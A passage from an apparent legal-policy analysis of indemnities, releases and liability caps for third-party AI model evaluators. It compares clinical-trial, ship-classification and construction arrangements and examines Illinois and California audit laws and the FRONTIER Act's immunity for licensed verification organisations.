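The sponsor controls the defence, as usual, and the hospital may lose the indemnity if it admits fault without the sponsor's consent. But the sponsor must consult the hospital about its arguments and cannot settle without the hospital's approval. The hospital also keeps the indemnity if it makes a statement that the law requires, or makes one properly in an accident report or disciplinary procedure. An AI evaluator that expects to report incidents to a regulator would need the same exception.

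The agreement separately limits what the hospital owes the sponsor. The cap is ordinarily the fees for the whole trial, but it is twice the value of the contract for deliberate breaches and for breaches of certain clauses, such as those on confidentiality and data protection. Neither side can recover lost profits from the other, and no limit applies to fraud or to deaths and injuries caused by negligence.

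The IRAS guidance says that these caps might not fully compensate a sponsor, but that the risk of paying gives hospitals "an additional incentive" to take precautions. That risk is probably not enough on its own, since a cap equal to the fee was far too low to keep the evaluator careful in the earlier model. Hospitals have a stronger incentive to be careful because they remain exposed to patients' claims for their own negligence. However, NHS hospitals belong to a state scheme that covers those claims, which weakens this incentive. An AI evaluator exposed to similar claims without such a scheme would have the full incentive.

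The exclusion for departures from protocol would suit a contract that hires an evaluator to run a fixed list of tests. But an evaluator hired to find new ways round a model's safeguards should improvise, and this exclusion would penalise it for doing so. A contract for that work could exclude negligence but not departures from protocol.

Patients bear some of the risk that these contracts do not cover. Oxford University Hospitals warns that the NHS scheme does not cover harm that occurs without negligence, so the hospital cannot promise in advance to pay for it, and only the sponsor is left to compensate the patient. Under the industry guidelines attached to the model agreement, sponsors should compensate seriously injured patients in later-stage trials without requiring proof of negligence, but "without legal commitment". A sponsor may also pay less, or nothing, if the injury came from a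 doctor's mistake or a significant departure from the protocol.

The guidelines give more protection to people in first-stage trials who cannot expect any medical benefit. The sponsor must give them a legally binding promise to compensate them for any injury the trial causes. It is then supposed to pay quickly and argue afterwards with the research organisation over who should bear the cost. If AI developers made that promise to outsiders, the people injured in the worked example would receive their full $50 million. The developer could then claim against the evaluator, which would still have its $6 million at stake. Unlike a plain indemnity and release, this would pay outsiders without removing the evaluator's reason to be careful.

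Even a binding promise of compensation protects participants only if the sponsor can pay. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered multiple organ failure after receiving an experimental antibody, TGN1412, at a private unit in a London hospital. The sponsor, a small German company called TeGenero, was insolvent within months and reportedly had only £2 million of insurance. Under the 2026 guidance, sponsors should either buy insurance or show that they have a separate fund that would compensate participants even if the sponsor went out of business.

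### Ship classification societies

A classification society writes technical standards for ships, inspects ships against them and issues certificates. The shipowner pays the society, and an owner who dislikes the result can move to another one. Insurers and charterers expect a certificate, so owners can hardly do without one. This makes the societies gatekeepers, which most AI evaluators are not yet.

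Classification societies usually limit what they owe in their contracts. For years Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian society, limited compensation to ten times its fee, with a maximum of $2 million. In the worked example, ten times the fee would be $4 million, which would be enough to keep the evaluator careful, but the $2 million maximum would not. US courts have been open to the argument that a small fee implies a small risk. In *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), a shipowner sought $264 million from a society that had charged $85,000. A federal appeals court rejected the claim and treated the gap between the two figures as strong evidence that the parties had not intended the society to bear such a loss.

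Outsiders who never signed these contracts have tried suing for negligence. In *The Nicholas H* (1995), a classification society's surveyor let a cracked ship continue its voyage after temporary repairs. The ship sank about a week later with cargo worth roughly $6 million. International rules limited what the shipowner had to pay, so the cargo's owners sued the society for the rest. The House of Lords held by four to one that the society owed them no duty of care. Lord Steyn thought liability would add a needless layer of insurance and might make societies unwilling to inspect the ships that most needed it.

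The *Erika* case had the opposite outcome. The tanker broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had recently renewed the ship's certificate after an inspection. A Paris court later found that the inspection had fallen short of professional standards. French public bodies and environmental groups sought damages from RINA, among others.

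The international convention on oil pollution might have blocked the claims against RINA. Under the convention, victims claim from the shipowner's insurer and then from a fund financed by oil importers, without having to prove fault. In return, they generally cannot sue others who provide services to the ship unless those people caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. RINA also argued that it shared Malta's immunity as a state because it inspected ships on Malta's behalf. In 2012 France's highest court upheld RINA's criminal conviction and its liability for damages, holding that RINA had been reckless and so could not rely on the convention.

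The treaty is the most useful part of this arrangement for AI policy, because it protects the inspector only after providing another source of money for victims. In the *Erika* case, about €185 million was available from the insurer and the fund. AI has no equivalent, so if a court applied *The Nicholas H* to an AI evaluator and the developer was bankrupt, injured people might have nobody to pay them.

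After the *Erika* sank, EU law also let governments that have to pay for a classification society's mistakes recover the money from the society they appointed. Member states may cap the amount recovered for negligence, but no lower than €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. There is no cap if the society was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. A government that hires private firms to test AI models could use similar terms.

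### Construction contracts

On building sites, the stronger party usually demands the indemnity. A main contractor may require a small subcontractor to cover all injury claims, including those caused by the main contractor's own negligence. Many US states void such clauses, partly because subcontractors cannot refuse them and partly because they give the main contractor less reason to keep the site safe. New York's statute voids an indemnity for the protected party's own negligence but allows one for the negligence of others. California's original rule voided indemnities only for harm that was solely the protected party's fault. Main contractors often avoid these laws by requiring the subcontractor's insurance policy to cover them too, which some states now also restrict.

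### Which arrangement suits which evaluation

| Arrangement | Who may be protected | Against whose claims | For which faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK company audit | Auditor | The company's | Negligence and breach of duty, down to a fair and reasonable limit that shareholders approve |
| German company audit | Auditor | The company's | Negligence, up to the statutory cap; gross negligence has a higher cap, or none for listed companies |
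| UK clinical trial: indemnity | Hospital | Injured participants' | Harm from the drug or the protocol, but not from the hospital's negligence or departures from the protocol |
| UK clinical trial: cap | Hospital | The sponsor's | Most breaches, including deliberate ones at a higher cap, but not fraud |
| Ship classification: contract | Society | The shipowner's | Usually negligence, up to the agreed limit |
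| Ship classification: oil pollution treaty | Society | Pollution victims' | Negligence, but not intentional or reckless damage |
| Construction in New York | Owner or contractor | Injured outsiders' | Other people's negligence, but not its own |

An evaluator that runs tests chosen by the developer is most like a hospital running a clinical trial. The developer designed the product and the tests, so it can reasonably cover everything except the evaluator's own carelessness. An expert who only comments on a developer's safety plan is closer to an ethics committee. Medicines Australia's *Form of Indemnity for Clinical Trials* has a version in which the sponsor also indemnifies institutions that review a trial's ethics without running it.

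The British and German limits are a better guide than a sponsor's indemnity for an evaluator that publishes its own verdict, as a company auditor does. None of these arrangements closely resembles private advice to a developer's engineers, but an ordinary negotiated cap on liability for that advice does little harm to anyone outside the contract.

If developers needed a certificate from an evaluator, the evaluator would resemble a classification society, and its clients could likewise look for a more lenient one. A private firm that tests models for a government is in a similar position, and after the *Erika* litigation it should not assume that it shares the government's immunity.

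A small nonprofit that signs a developer's standard supplier form is most like the subcontractor. It may be promising to pay for the developer's own negligence, and New York's statute will not protect it because the statute covers only construction and similar work.

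## What do AI audit laws and bills say about evaluators' liability?

Illinois and California passed three laws on AI auditing in 2026, and none of them mentions indemnities, releases or liability caps. Regulators and courts might still read the laws' general rules on independence as covering such clauses. The leading federal bill does not mention the clauses either, but it would make many of them unnecessary by giving licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits over the worst accidents.

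### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law in July 2026. From 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reporting. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

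A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. An indemnity arguably creates a financial interest, because its value depends on the developer's survival. But the Act expressly allows fees, so "financial interest" can't include every right to be paid by the developer. A court might well limit the phrase to shares, loans and similar investments. A liability cap is even less likely to count, because it gives the auditor no claim on the developer.

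The payment rule probably doesn't apply to an ordinary indemnity, because protection that covers the auditor whatever it concludes does not formally depend on the result. In practice, though, an indemnity is worth most after a favourable report, since outsiders have little reason to sue an auditor who warned them. A clause that covered only favourable reports would be much easier to challenge.

Another possible route is the Act's requirement that audits be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants use that phrase for their own professional standards, which require independence. If the phrase means the same thing in the Act, the accountants' rules on indemnities might apply too, including the AICPA ruling that allows an indemnity against lies by a client's managers. But the legislature may have meant something looser, because accountants wrote those standards for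 financial statements.

The Act penalises developers, not auditors. A developer that fails to get an independent audit can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the state's Attorney General decided that an indemnity had destroyed an auditor's independence, the developer would pay. The SEC, by contrast, pursued the accountants who had put indemnities in their letters. Penalising the developer makes some sense in AI, where the developer usually has more power over the contract.

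The Illinois Act gives injured people no new right to sue over violations, but it preserves existing rights and remedies. An auditor can therefore still face a contract claim from the developer or, where Illinois law allows one, a negligence claim from an outsider. An Illinois auditor has the same reasons to want an indemnity and a liability cap as before the Act, and perhaps more, because outsiders will be able to read and rely on its published report.

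### California

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an auditor apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to be designated an independent verification organisation (IVO). The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, and no developer has to hire an IVO.

When it writes them, the agency must consider whether an IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment. An IVO may charge the developer reasonable market rates but may not accept payment that depends on its findings. It should also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, "including, as appropriate, through contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies".

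The agency could use the words "contractual safeguards" to justify opposite rules. It might ban indemnities from the contracts, reasoning that an IVO should not depend on a developer to pay its debts. Or it might require the developer to release the IVO from claims over unfavourable findings, since a developer could threaten such claims to control what the IVO concludes. The provision is about the developer's control over conclusions, so it fits a narrow release better than a ban on indemnities.

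The agency's duty to align its criteria, where practicable, with existing professional and regulatory audit standards would better support a ban. Those standards include the SEC's policy on indemnities for negligence and the AICPA's ruling, and the agency would have to choose between the two on indemnities against managers' lies. It would have less guidance on caps, which the bank regulators forbade but the SEC's texts do not mention.

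Failing to meet a standard under SB 813 does not by itself make anyone liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but not conclusive. Developers therefore have a reason to want a favourable audit, and injured people have a reason to attack the auditor's work even when they are suing only the developer.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the other law, which requires auditors to register with the same agency before carrying out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may fall outside that definition, so nonprofits like METR might not have to register for much of the work they do now.

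Under AB 1405, a registered auditor may not audit a company if it has any financial or other tie to that company that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie. This rule is broader than the one in Illinois because it covers relationships as well as financial interests and depends on their likely effect. An indemnity is a continuing financial relationship, and the SEC has long argued that it makes auditors less objective. The agency that administers AB 1405 could plausibly apply the rule to indemnities as written. It could also settle the question by adopting further independence standards, which the law allows.

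Licensed accountants would escape such a standard in many cases. Under AB 1405, accountants performing an assurance engagement count as meeting all the independence requirements, including any the agency adds, if they follow the AICPA's code and the other rules of their profession. If the agency banned every indemnity, a safety nonprofit would have to refuse an indemnity against a developer's lies, but an accounting firm bidding for the same audit could apparently accept it, as long as the AICPA still allowed such clauses. The legislature would probably have to amend the law to treat the two alike.

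AB 1405 could also weaken releases and caps even without a rule about independence, because it creates several legal duties for auditors, and breaching them could count as a "violation of law" under section 1668 of the California Civil Code. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, where appropriate ones exist, and to use staff who together have the skills the audit needs.

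Today, a California court would very probably enforce the liability cap of the evaluator that carelessly tested a model only in English. If the evaluator did the same in a covered audit in 2029, and a recognised standard called for testing in several languages, the developer could argue that the carelessness also violated the law and that the cap was void. A court could still distinguish a cap from a full release, or decide that the legislature meant removal from the registry to be the main sanction. An indemnity would be safer from this argument, because it leaves the auditor responsible to the people it injured.

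### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of evaluator

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require two kinds of outside check. A "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over the past 36 months, would have to hire a compliance auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its safety measures were good enough.

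The IVO would report at least every six months to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. This would make IVOs more like gatekeepers than today's evaluators are, although the government would make the final decision.

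For compliance auditors, the bill repeats the Illinois rules almost word for word. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would instead write regulations on conflicts of interest and funding, and could license only applicants that had shown they were independent of the AI industry. Those regulations could forbid indemnities, but the bill does not require them to.

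### The immunity

Section 5(q) of the bill gives a licensed IVO immunity from "all claims for loss" arising from a catastrophic risk that materialises in a model it has assessed. The IVO must have held its licence when it made the assessment. The immunity applies under both federal and state law, and the wording is broad enough to cover claims by the developer as well as by outsiders.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model providing weapons help that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

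The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The victim must prove both the misconduct and its role in the injury by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities usual in civil cases. An IVO that complied with the section and all applicable regulations and guidance cannot, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct.

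The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 US law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the wrongdoer must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that faked its results to keep a client might fit this definition, but one that knowingly skipped half its tests to meet a deadline might not, because its purpose was only to finish on time.

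Victims would also find it hard to gather evidence. They could not demand internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. The public version of the IVO's report may contain redactions, and the Under Secretary's copies would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Victims might therefore have to describe deliberate wrongdoing in detail before seeing any documents that could show it.

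The immunity would therefore protect an IVO more than any contract could. In New York or California, the evaluator whose staff knew that its software was recording crashed tests as safe answers would risk losing its liability cap because of gross negligence. If it were a licensed IVO and the result was a catastrophe, it would probably be immune. Even an IVO that had taken a bribe to hide the danger would owe the victims nothing if the catastrophe destroyed property but did not kill or seriously injure anyone. Prosecutors could still charge the IVO, since knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

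| Claim | Would the immunity apply? |
|---|---|
| A cyberattack destroys $5 billion of property after a careless assessment | Yes |
| The same attack after the IVO deliberately hid the danger | Yes, if nobody is killed or seriously injured |
| A weapon kills 60 people after a careless assessment | Yes |
| A weapon kills 60 people after wilful misconduct by the IVO | No, if their families meet the standard of proof |
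| An accident kills 20 people and causes little property damage | Probably not |
| The developer loses sales because the IVO wrongly reported a danger | No |
| An IVO employee leaks the developer's trade secrets | No, unless the loss arises from a catastrophe |
| A catastrophe follows a careless audit by an annual compliance auditor without an IVO licence | No |

### What the immunity leaves out

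The bill's threshold for a catastrophe has the strange effect of exposing an IVO to more liability when fewer people die. An IVO that carelessly approved a model could face a negligence claim from every family if the model helped someone kill 20 people, but would face none if it helped someone kill 60. An IVO could argue that a catastrophic risk had "materialised" even though fewer people died than the definition requires, but this stretches the text.

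The $70 million of losses in the worked example fall below the property threshold, so the immunity would apply only if more than 50 people had died or been seriously injured. Otherwise the evaluator would want an indemnity and a cap as much as it would without the immunity.

Compliance auditors have no immunity, even after a catastrophe, unless they also hold an IVO licence. One firm might try to do both jobs for the same developer. The immunity depends on whether the IVO assessed the model and held a licence at the time, but does not clearly require the claim to concern that assessment. A firm sued over a careless compliance audit could therefore argue that its IVO work also protected it from that claim. Congress could rule out this argument by limiting the immunity to work done under the licence.

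An IVO may hire specialists, such as a biosecurity group, for part of an assessment. The bill makes these subcontractors "stand in the place of" the IVO and take on its obligations, but does not expressly extend the IVO's immunity to them. A small laboratory could therefore face claims from which the much larger firm that hired it is immune. The individual who signs the report has the same problem, because the immunity is for the organisation.

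Subcontractors and individuals would therefore still have good reason to ask for an indemnity, preferably from the developer. The immunity covers "all claims for loss" relating to a catastrophe, so an IVO might be able to use it to avoid honouring its own indemnity. An indemnity from the developer would not have that weakness.

### A licence at stake instead of money

If IVOs do not have to fear damages, their main incentive under the bill to be careful is the threat of losing their licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that misled the government in its application, failed to follow its approved plan in a way that seriously affected its work, lost its independence, used obsolete methods or breached its duties under the bill.

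The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of safety. The IVO could avoid this only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer had not carried out the fix. Having been careful would not be a defence, so an IVO that followed the best methods available and missed a flaw nobody could have found would apparently lose its licence, although it would have won a negligence case.

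This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems. An IVO loses its licence if it understates a danger, but keeps it if it warns of the danger and recommends an adequate fix that the developer ignores. An indemnity cannot transfer the loss of a licence to the developer, but the developer could promise to pay the IVO for the business it loses as a result. The Under Secretary's regulations should forbid that promise for revocation to have any force.

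Revocation can also come before an accident. The Under Secretary may order a further assessment at any time to reproduce or check an IVO's findings, and the IVO could lose its licence if the second team found a serious flaw that the first had missed. A lawsuit usually begins only after someone has suffered a loss, which is much too late for a catastrophe.

How well this works depends partly on how much a licence is worth to the evaluator. In the earlier model, an evaluator needed about $3.3 million at stake before it would test thoroughly. A nonprofit that earns $200,000 a year after costs would take almost 17 years to make that much, although its staff may have other reasons to want it to survive. A licence would be worth far more to a firm that earned large profits from several developers.

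It also depends on whether the Under Secretary is willing to use the power. The bill makes provision for a possible shortage of IVOs. Very large developers would not have to hire one until a year after the first IVO with room for a client got its licence, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of IVOs and their capacity. If there were only two or three, closing one could leave a developer with nobody to assess its models, so the Under Secretary might prefer to find that the IVO had met its duties. The bill lets the regulations provide for corrective action as well as loss of licence, but it contains no fines for IVOs. Its civil penalties for breaking the verification rules, up to $1 million a day, apply only to developers.

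Revocation does not compensate victims. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that also set up a fund for people seriously injured by the products it protects. The oil pollution treaty has a fund too, but the FRONTIER Act does not, so victims of a catastrophe would depend on the developer for compensation.

### What happens to indemnities

An IVO that cannot owe damages for a catastrophe does not need a developer to indemnify it against them. Its largest risk would be gone, but it might still want the developer to cover the legal costs of defending itself if a family accused it of wilful misconduct.

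Immunity could leave victims worse off than an indemnity would. In the worked example, victims who could not sue the developer directly still received the full $50 million because of the indemnity. If more than 50 of them were seriously injured, the immunity would apply and they would get nothing, since there would be no liability for the indemnity to cover.

If a court instead held the developer responsible for 80% of the harm and nobody paid the immune IVO's 20% share, the victims would receive $40 million. They would have received $42 million with no clause and no immunity, and $50 million with an indemnity. The immunity would not reduce their compensation if courts made the developer pay for the whole loss.

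The immunity would also remove one of the IVO's reasons to test carefully, which is the concern that led the SEC to object to indemnities. It would do so more completely than most contracts, because it would bar claims by both the developer and outsiders. But it would be less likely than an indemnity to bias the IVO, because Congress would grant it and the developer could neither offer it as a reward for a mild report nor take it away.

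The claims that remain pose the more serious risk of bias. Suppose an IVO carelessly concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary suspends it for 45 days, the maximum for a provisional order. The smallest developer covered by the IVO rules would have averaged about $4.6 million a day in revenue over the previous three years. If all of that revenue came from the suspended model, the developer would lose about $205 million in sales. Because no catastrophe happened, the immunity would not apply, and the developer could try to recover its losses from the IVO.

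An IVO would thus be immune if it carelessly missed a catastrophe, but not if it carelessly raised a false alarm. A developer that sued over a false alarm might well lose, because courts often protect honest reports to public authorities and the bill would require the IVO to refer any danger it found. Even so, a nonprofit with $6 million might soften its findings to avoid the lawsuit. The licensing rules discourage this, but an IVO could reasonably fear a certain fight with its client more than the possible loss of its license years later.

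The parties could fix much of this by contract. If the developer waived any claim over good-faith warnings and referrals, the IVO could report a danger without risking its survival. Congress could also write that protection into the bill. The protection would encourage candid reporting more than the current immunity does, and would leave the IVO liable for carelessly missing a danger.

### Reasons for the immunity, and the bill's prospects

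The bill's sponsors have said little in public about why IVOs should be immune. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the licences, the reports and the penalties on developers, but not the immunity. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, defended the bill as a whole, saying it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

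The best argument for the immunity is probably that developers could not obey the law without it. The bill would require them to hire IVOs, and few organisations may want to assess the most dangerous models if one mistake could lead to a billion-dollar claim, as Brundage and colleagues feared.

This argument applies more to large firms than to small ones. Immunity can save a nonprofit with $6 million at most $6 million. A consultancy with billions in assets has far more to lose and might refuse to apply for a licence without protection. The immunity could therefore bring large firms into the market. But liability would have given those firms the strongest reason to be careful, and they are the best able to pay victims.

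Supporters could get most of the benefit with a narrower rule. A high statutory cap, like the German one for auditors of listed companies, would give insurers a known maximum while keeping IVOs financially exposed. Even if Congress kept the immunity for negligence, it could let victims sue over gross negligence and deliberate misconduct that causes only property damage. Liability for fraud seems unlikely to deter an honest IVO from accepting a licence.

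The FRONTIER Act had made little progress by the autumn. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the co-sponsors, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained. But efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have become law by December 2026.

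If the federal bill passed, it would override state laws that impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the Illinois law, by bill number, among the targets. California's AB 1405 might survive in part, because it regulates auditors rather than developers. An organisation could then have federal immunity for a catastrophe but still owe duties of independence and competence under California law in its other audits.

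| Law or bill | Must developers hire the evaluator? | May pay depend on results? | Sanction for the evaluator | Lawsuits against the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Yes, from 2028 | No | None in the Act | Existing law applies |
| California SB 813 | No | No, under the criteria for designation | Suspension or loss of designation | Failing a standard does not by itself create liability |
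| California AB 1405 | No, but only registered auditors may do covered audits | Only "reasonable compensation" is expressly acceptable | Removal from the registry | Not addressed |
| FRONTIER Act: compliance auditor | Yes, for large developers | No | None in the bill | Existing law applies |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO | Yes, for very large developers | Left to regulations | Loss of licence | Immune after a catastrophe, with one exception |

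### Protecting the developer, or requiring insurance

Ohio's House Bill 628 also deals with independent verification, but it would protect developers that pass. If a verified developer had a strong defence, injured people could have more reason to sue the organisation that verified it, and that organisation could have more reason to demand an indemnity from the developer. The indemnity would partly cancel the developer's protection, because the developer would be paying for the same harm through its evaluator.

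The EU's AI Act (2024) keeps notified bodies liable and requires them to have appropriate liability insurance, to help ensure they can pay. Notified bodies are the organisations that governments authorise to certify some high-risk AI systems. A notified body does not need the insurance if its government assumes the liability under national law or carries out the assessment itself. The Act does not set a minimum amount of cover. It also does not require notified bodies to certify general-purpose frontier models, so the evaluators who test those models for developers do not have to carry this insurance.

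## Should regulators prohibit these clauses?

Nobody writing about AI evaluation appears to have proposed a ban specifically on indemnities, releases and caps. Some writers want evaluators to lose money when they are wrong, while others want to protect them from lawsuits. Regulators have several options between banning all these clauses and allowing them all, and the best one depends on who is testing the model and why.

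### Five possible rules

A full ban would extend the SEC's position on indemnities to every clause that reduces what an evaluator owes. The SEC's texts do not mention caps, so the regulator would have to take the rule on caps from the bank regulators. The parties could still agree to arbitration, and the evaluator could still buy insurance with its own money.

A minimum-cap rule would forbid indemnities and releases but allow a high enough cap on the developer's claims. For example, a contract could cap the evaluator's liability to the developer at $4 million, but a cap of $400,000 would be void. The minimum would have to be a fixed sum, not a multiple of the fee, because some evaluators work for free.

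A misconduct rule would forbid protection only for the evaluator's own gross negligence and knowing falsehoods. It would allow this clause: *The Developer will pay all claims against the Evaluator and give up its own, unless the Evaluator was grossly negligent or knowingly made a false statement.* Courts in New York and California already refuse to enforce many releases that cover such conduct. The rule would change more for indemnities, because New York courts enforce them for anything short of intentional harm.

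A disclosure rule would allow any clause that a court would enforce, as long as the evaluator's published report described it. For example, the report might say, *The Developer will pay claims that others bring against us over this report, and cannot recover more than $400,000 from us.* Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, exclusions and level of assurance, and a sentence about liability could be added to these.

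With no rule, the parties could agree to anything and keep it secret, and only the courts would limit what they could enforce.

| Rule | Indemnity against outsiders' claims | Release of the developer's claims | Cap on the developer's claims | Must the report describe the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | No |
| Minimum-cap rule | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed at or above the minimum | No |
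| Misconduct rule | Allowed, but not for gross negligence or knowing falsehood | Same | Same | No |
| Disclosure rule | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Yes |
| No rule | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No |

A regulator could add disclosure to the minimum-cap rule or the misconduct rule at little cost.

### Why forbid them?

The main argument for a ban is that a developer should not be able to use a contract to remove its evaluator's incentive to be careful. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Weil (2026) makes a similar point about licensed verification organisations. Weil expects developers to shop for lenient verifiers, much as securities issuers did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. In Weil's view, "competition yields accuracy only when there is a cost to being wrong". Weil does not discuss indemnities, but an indemnity combined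 with a release removes most of that cost.

Defenders of the clauses can reply that the developer will insist on careful testing because it bears the cost. That reply is weakest when a law requires the audit, because the developer may be paying for a passing result rather than for information.

Under Weil's proposal, developers would have to carry liability insurance, and their insurers would assess the risk or hire evaluators to do it. An indemnity from such an insurer, or ordinary insurance, would be less likely to bias the evaluator than an indemnity from the developer. A ban should therefore cover promises to protect an evaluator only when they come from the company under test or anyone acting for it.

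Another argument for a ban is that readers of a report cannot see the contract behind it. A hospital choosing a model cannot tell whether the evaluator would lose $6 million or nothing if its favourable report turned out to be careless. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) expects the public to treat AI certificates as broad approval of a product even when the evaluator had limited access and checked only one issue, such as bias. A secret indemnity would be another reason why the report deserves less trust than readers give it.

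A regulator could require disclosure of the clauses instead of forbidding them. Insurers and large customers could probably understand the terms and demand better ones, but disclosure does little for people who never read the report. Weil points out that Underwriters Laboratories, a US product-testing company, can take manufacturers' money and still test rigorously because the people who buy a product are usually the people it could hurt. An AI model, however, might attack a company that has never dealt with its developer and has had no opportunity to read the report and choose a safer model.

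### Would evaluators leave the market?

Evaluators that lose their protection may charge more or stop working. The timing makes this a serious risk in Illinois, where audits become compulsory in 2028. When the state adopted its law, the field had roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that auditors will need demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models. The law left open who would do the audits, according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in the accounting trade publication CPA Practice Advisor.

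The bank regulators heard similar warnings in 2005 and replied that most audit engagement letters already did not include the clauses. This is only weak evidence about AI, because nobody outside the field knows how many evaluators now rely on such protection.

The higher price is easier to defend. In the earlier model, an evaluator that tested thoroughly and expected to be liable had to charge $160,000 more than the cost of a basic test. That is about 0.03% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer the Illinois audit rule covers. But a nonprofit that charges nothing has no fee to raise, so a ban would increase its risk without increasing its income.

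The more serious problem is that a ban could drive away the firms on which it would have the most effect. An organisation with almost no assets loses little from a ban, but a firm with billions might decide that the work is not worth the risk. Requiring every evaluator to have substantial assets or insurance would prevent this, but would exclude many of the nonprofits that do the work now.

An oversight body could discipline poor evaluators without excluding them. Brundage and colleagues propose one modelled on the PCAOB, which could set standards, withdraw auditors' accreditation and fine them for serious violations. They suggest the body might check quality by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

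### What if nobody can pay?

The largest losses from AI may be impossible to insure. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and accepts that no private insurer could cover an AI catastrophe on that scale. Langenbucher expects even ordinary cover to be expensive, because AI laws are vague and lawsuits are hard to predict. If insurers will not protect an evaluator, a ban on indemnities would stop the developer, the only other company likely to protect it, from doing so.

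But liability beyond an evaluator's assets gives the evaluator no further reason to be careful. A regulator could therefore relax the minimum-cap rule by letting the developer cover claims above the minimum, much as an insurer pays claims above a deductible.

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example had to pay the first $4 million of all claims, and the developer paid the rest of the outsiders' claims and gave up its own claims. The outsiders would receive their full $50 million. The evaluator would pay $4 million of that and have $2 million left, which might be enough to stay in business. The developer would bear $66 million, which is its own $20 million loss plus the other $46 million owed to the outsiders.

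In the earlier model, that evaluator would still test thoroughly, because it would have more than $3.3 million at stake. In the earlier example about bias, it would also resist pressure to soften its report, because a reassuring report would cost it $2 million on average and a candid one $1 million in lost work.

This arrangement still makes the evaluator depend on the developer for everything above $4 million, and it fails if the developer is bankrupt. For the largest catastrophes, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the harm that any one of them causes, with possible government support. A clause between one developer and one evaluator would make little difference to losses of that size.

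Opponents of a ban can also point out that many evaluators could not pay an ordinary judgment. In the earlier model, the evaluator with $1 million chose the basic test even without protection. Langenbucher adds that new firms have not yet built reputations to lose, so some may find it rational to please their clients.

Banning these clauses could make some small evaluators more honest. If softening a report gives an evaluator with $1 million a 50% chance of losing it all in a lawsuit, softening costs it $500,000 on average. It therefore has a financial reason to stay candid if the client's future work is worth less than that. A full indemnity would remove this reason. But an evaluator with only three or four clients may often have more than $500,000 of work at risk, in which case the ban would not help.

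### Protecting careful evaluators

Several proposals for AI would give evaluators more protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that fear of legal trouble can lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. It suggests that contracts include a safe harbour for tests within the agreed scope and findings reported through the agreed process. The evaluator would lose this protection if it departed from the agreed methods. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar safe harbour for outside researchers, which "would indemnify public interest safety research".

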